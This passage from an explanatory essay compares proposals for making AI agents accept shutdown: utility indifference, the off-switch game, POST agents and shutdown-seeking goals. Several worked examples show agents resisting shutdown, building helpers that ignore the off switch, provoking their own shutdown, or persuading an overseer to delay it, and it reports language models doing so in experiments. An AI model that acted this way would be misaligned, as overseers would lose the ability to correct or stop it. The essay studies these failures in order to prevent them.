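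But an agent that acts on this belief has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the robot can program a helper to polish the floor. A helper that obeys the button would produce a floor worth 9.99, and one that ignores it would produce a floor worth 10. *U_S* rates a complete shutdown at 0 and a shutdown that leaves a helper running at –1,000. After a press, the correction added to *U_S* is 9.99 with the obedient helper and 1,010 with the other, so the totals are 9.99 and 10. The robot therefore builds the helper that ignores the button. Increasing the penalty wouldn't help, because the correction would increase by the same amount. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch among the aims of the approach, and this version fails to achieve it.

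An indifferent agent may also get itself switched off for bad reasons. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 10 or nothing, so it expects 5 if it just watches. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 if there is no press, and the correction also gives it 10 if there is one. It therefore builds the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

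Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. They expect the agent's neglect of the switch to be harder to fix because it follows from the correction itself. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids this neglect but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

They also point out that a safe shutdown is hard to define. An agent running heavy machinery on a building site could endanger people nearby if it stopped immediately, but if it had to take down everything it had built first, it might need to stay on for days.

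Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can meet all five criteria across the class of problems he considers. He proposes several separate goals in a strict order, with deference to people ranked above the task, so that no amount of cleaning could make up for ignoring the shutdown button. Such an order needs careful limits, because, as Soares and colleagues warn, an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

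### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that aims to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action as a random variable. The person knows the action's value, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is.

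Suppose the robot could tidy away the papers on its owner's desk. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner would be pleased, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner would be furious, worth –10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets an informed owner decide whether to switch it off, it gets 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, an average of 6. It therefore does better by leaving the owner able to use the switch.

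But people make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 – 0.4 × 0.1 × 10, or 5.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Let an informed person decide | Let a person who errs one time in ten decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the owner errs one time in ten, the robot gains by deferring only while it is less than 90 per cent confident. A robot that is certain gets 10 by acting and 9 by deferring, so it has no reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person signals a preference and the robot learns from it. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain,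 and even then uncertainty may not be enough.

According to a theorem Elliott Thornley published in 2024, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will try to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theorem leaves out what the agent would do after someone asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating things it finds on walks to leaving them, but drops them when he asks. Similarly, an agent that cares about people should treat a request to shut down as evidence that something is wrong and become less confident in its plan, especially if the person asking says that the danger is serious.

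An order to stop lowers the robot's confidence more if it thinks people are reliable. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that its owner wants the papers moved, and the owner tells it to stop. If it thinks the owner is wrong one time in ten, its confidence falls to 68 per cent. Moving the papers is then still worth about 3.6, so it carries on. If it thinks the owner is wrong one time in a hundred, its confidence falls to 16 per cent and it stops.

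Soares and colleagues make the more basic objection that an agent can be uncertain about the wrong thing. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

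### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a condition that would protect people even if an agent had learned the wrong goal. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. Among lives that end at noon, the cleaning robot would prefer those with more clean rooms, but it would have no preference between any life that ends at noon and any that ends at six.

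Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them randomly. Having no preference is different from assigning the options equal payoffs. If the payoffs were equal, a slight change to either would create a preference. In Thornley's example, someone picks randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Similarly, no improvement to a longer life, however large, would make a POST agent prefer it to a shorter one.

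Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown half the time, as it might seem to, because a competent agent never treats any length of life as impossible. If the robot locks the door, its owner might still get in and switch it off at noon, and if it leaves the door open, the owner might forget about it until six. Both plans are therefore gambles over the same possible lengths of life, so the robot can prefer one to the other.

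He argues that the agent will prefer a plan that gives up nothing to change the odds. If you have no preference among the flavours at an ice cream shop, and a wheel decides which one you get, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. In his main example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it, and resisting takes time in which it could have made one paperclip.

| | Total paperclips if shut down early | Total paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
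|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has the higher expected value, 1.8 against 1.2. A POST agent compares the plans separately for each length of life, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields more paperclips at both lengths. According to Thornley, such an agent acts roughly as you would if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

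The proof applies only where resisting shutdown would hinder the agent's task. If locking the door also kept out a muddy dog, the robot might clean more rooms however long it ran. It would then lock the door to clean more rooms, even though this would also stop its owner from coming in to switch it off.

### Training agents to choose by chance

To train such an agent, researchers run it through the same environment many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. They give it less reward for repeating a length of life it has already chosen. For collecting a coin worth *c* in run number *i*, the reward is

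$$r = \lambda^{a-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a life of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer life ten times in a row. Its next reward is multiplied by 0.59 if it chooses the longer life again, and by 1.69 if it chooses the shorter one. It can't deliberately alternate because it has no memory of its choices, so its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can in each run.

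Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents that collected coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown, then tested them on new ones. They scored how evenly each agent chose between shorter and longer runs, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for choosing each half the time. Ordinary agents scored 0, while agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm.

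The new agents also collected 74 per cent of the coins available in the length of life they chose, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the ordinary ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random may have kept the new agents from learning the training grids too closely.

They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and gave it the option of influencing a human overseer to delay its shutdown. It did so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained in the ordinary way. But a model choosing at random between the two options would do so 50 per cent of the time, so this result doesn't show that the model had learned anything beyond random choice.

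A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on LessWrong, has a better test. Two models with 8 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions in which they could give up some of their score to raise the chance that shutdown would come later.

| | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of delaying shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
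| Questions on which delaying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both averages ended well below 50 per cent, so the models had learned to do more than choose at random. But under Thornley's theory the probability should be zero, and 30 per cent would be far too high for an agent that had a real chance to resist. The Llama model also became less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its score for every length of life. It may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which is safer in some ways but isn't the neutrality the theory describes. Neither version tests the models on long tasks with real tools.

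### Is the cost worth paying?

Thorstad objects that POST agents would waste good opportunities. In one of his examples, a life lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer life. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss, because it compares an agent's life only with the best possible life of the same length.

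In practice, how much usefulness the agent loses could depend on what counts as being shut down. If an empty battery counts, the cleaning robot has no reason to stop work and recharge so that it can run for longer. Designers could count only shutdowns by people, but they would then have to train the robot to tell these from other shutdowns. Thornley argues that such agents would still be useful, because you can work well even if you believe you can't change when you will die. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

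Another worry is that the agent might fill in the gaps in its preferences, because a clever trader can sometimes get an agent with such gaps to pay for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to change its preferences.

Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary training is to produce agents that resist shutdown. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar suggests that this may be likely. Thorstad explains that they assume an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation where shutdown is one outcome among many, most of those reward functions favour staying on.

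Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. If it has learned to honour shutdown requests, it will probably honour unfamiliar ones too. I think he is right that models don't generalise at random, but this helps only if they have learned to honour shutdown requests in the first place. Some models in the shutdown experiments may have learned less thoroughly to stop when asked than to finish their tasks.

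### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent the final goal of being switched off, so that it would do useful work as a means to that end. For example, the cleaning robot's owner could keep the switch out of reach and promise to press it once the floor is clean. If the robot found a way to reach the switch, it would switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson compare this to a tripwire, because an AI that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming anyone.

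However, Soares and colleagues warned that the robot might misbehave to get itself switched off. Suppose the owner forgets to press the switch one time in ten after the robot cleans the floor, but only one time in a hundred when it starts smashing windows. A robot that cares only about being switched off will smash the windows. The owner could refuse to switch off a robot that misbehaves, but then the switch would be useless in an emergency.

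Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. One reason to agree is that the robot has to do only enough damage to persuade its owner to switch it off, while a robot that resists shutdown can go on doing damage for as long as it runs. But if a few broken windows didn't persuade the owner, a more capable robot could do something much worse. The goal would also need careful wording, because a robot that wanted to stay off forever would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it on again.

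### Copies and successors

Switching off one agent achieves little if its copies and helpers keep running. According to the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, many proposals for making agents accept shutdown are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on current systems. Besides its own method, the paper identifies two others that researchers have tested. Orseau and Armstrong use learning algorithms that they call safely interruptible. Hudson changes the training environment so that an agent accepts a shutdown request when it receives one, but otherwise acts as if it could refuse without penalty.

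| Proposal | Effect on copies and successors | Tested in language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent has no reason to make them obey the switch | No |
| Off-switch game | Not in the model, though an agent that gains by deferring would also gain from helpers that defer | No |
| Nayebi's ordered goals | His proofs extend to agents that create other agents | No; the results are mathematical |
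| POST | Exact copies are neutral too, but nothing guarantees this for other agents | Yes, in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters |
| Shutdown-seeking AI | Depends on whether the goal covers them; an agent that wants only its own process to end could leave helpers running | No |

In a comment on the later version, one of its authors accepts that a POST agent would create other agents if this helped it for every length of life, but offers two reassurances. An agent can copy itself exactly just by copying its parameters, while making a capable version that lacks neutrality would probably require new training, which people could watch for. And a POST agent wouldn't give up anything to hide its helpers in order to run for longer, so people would probably notice them.

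The first reassurance assumes that the agent has to make its own helpers. But a neutral agent that needed help with a task could install a ready-made model, as the Claude and GPT models did in Palisade's experiments. That model might have learned to keep running until the task was done.
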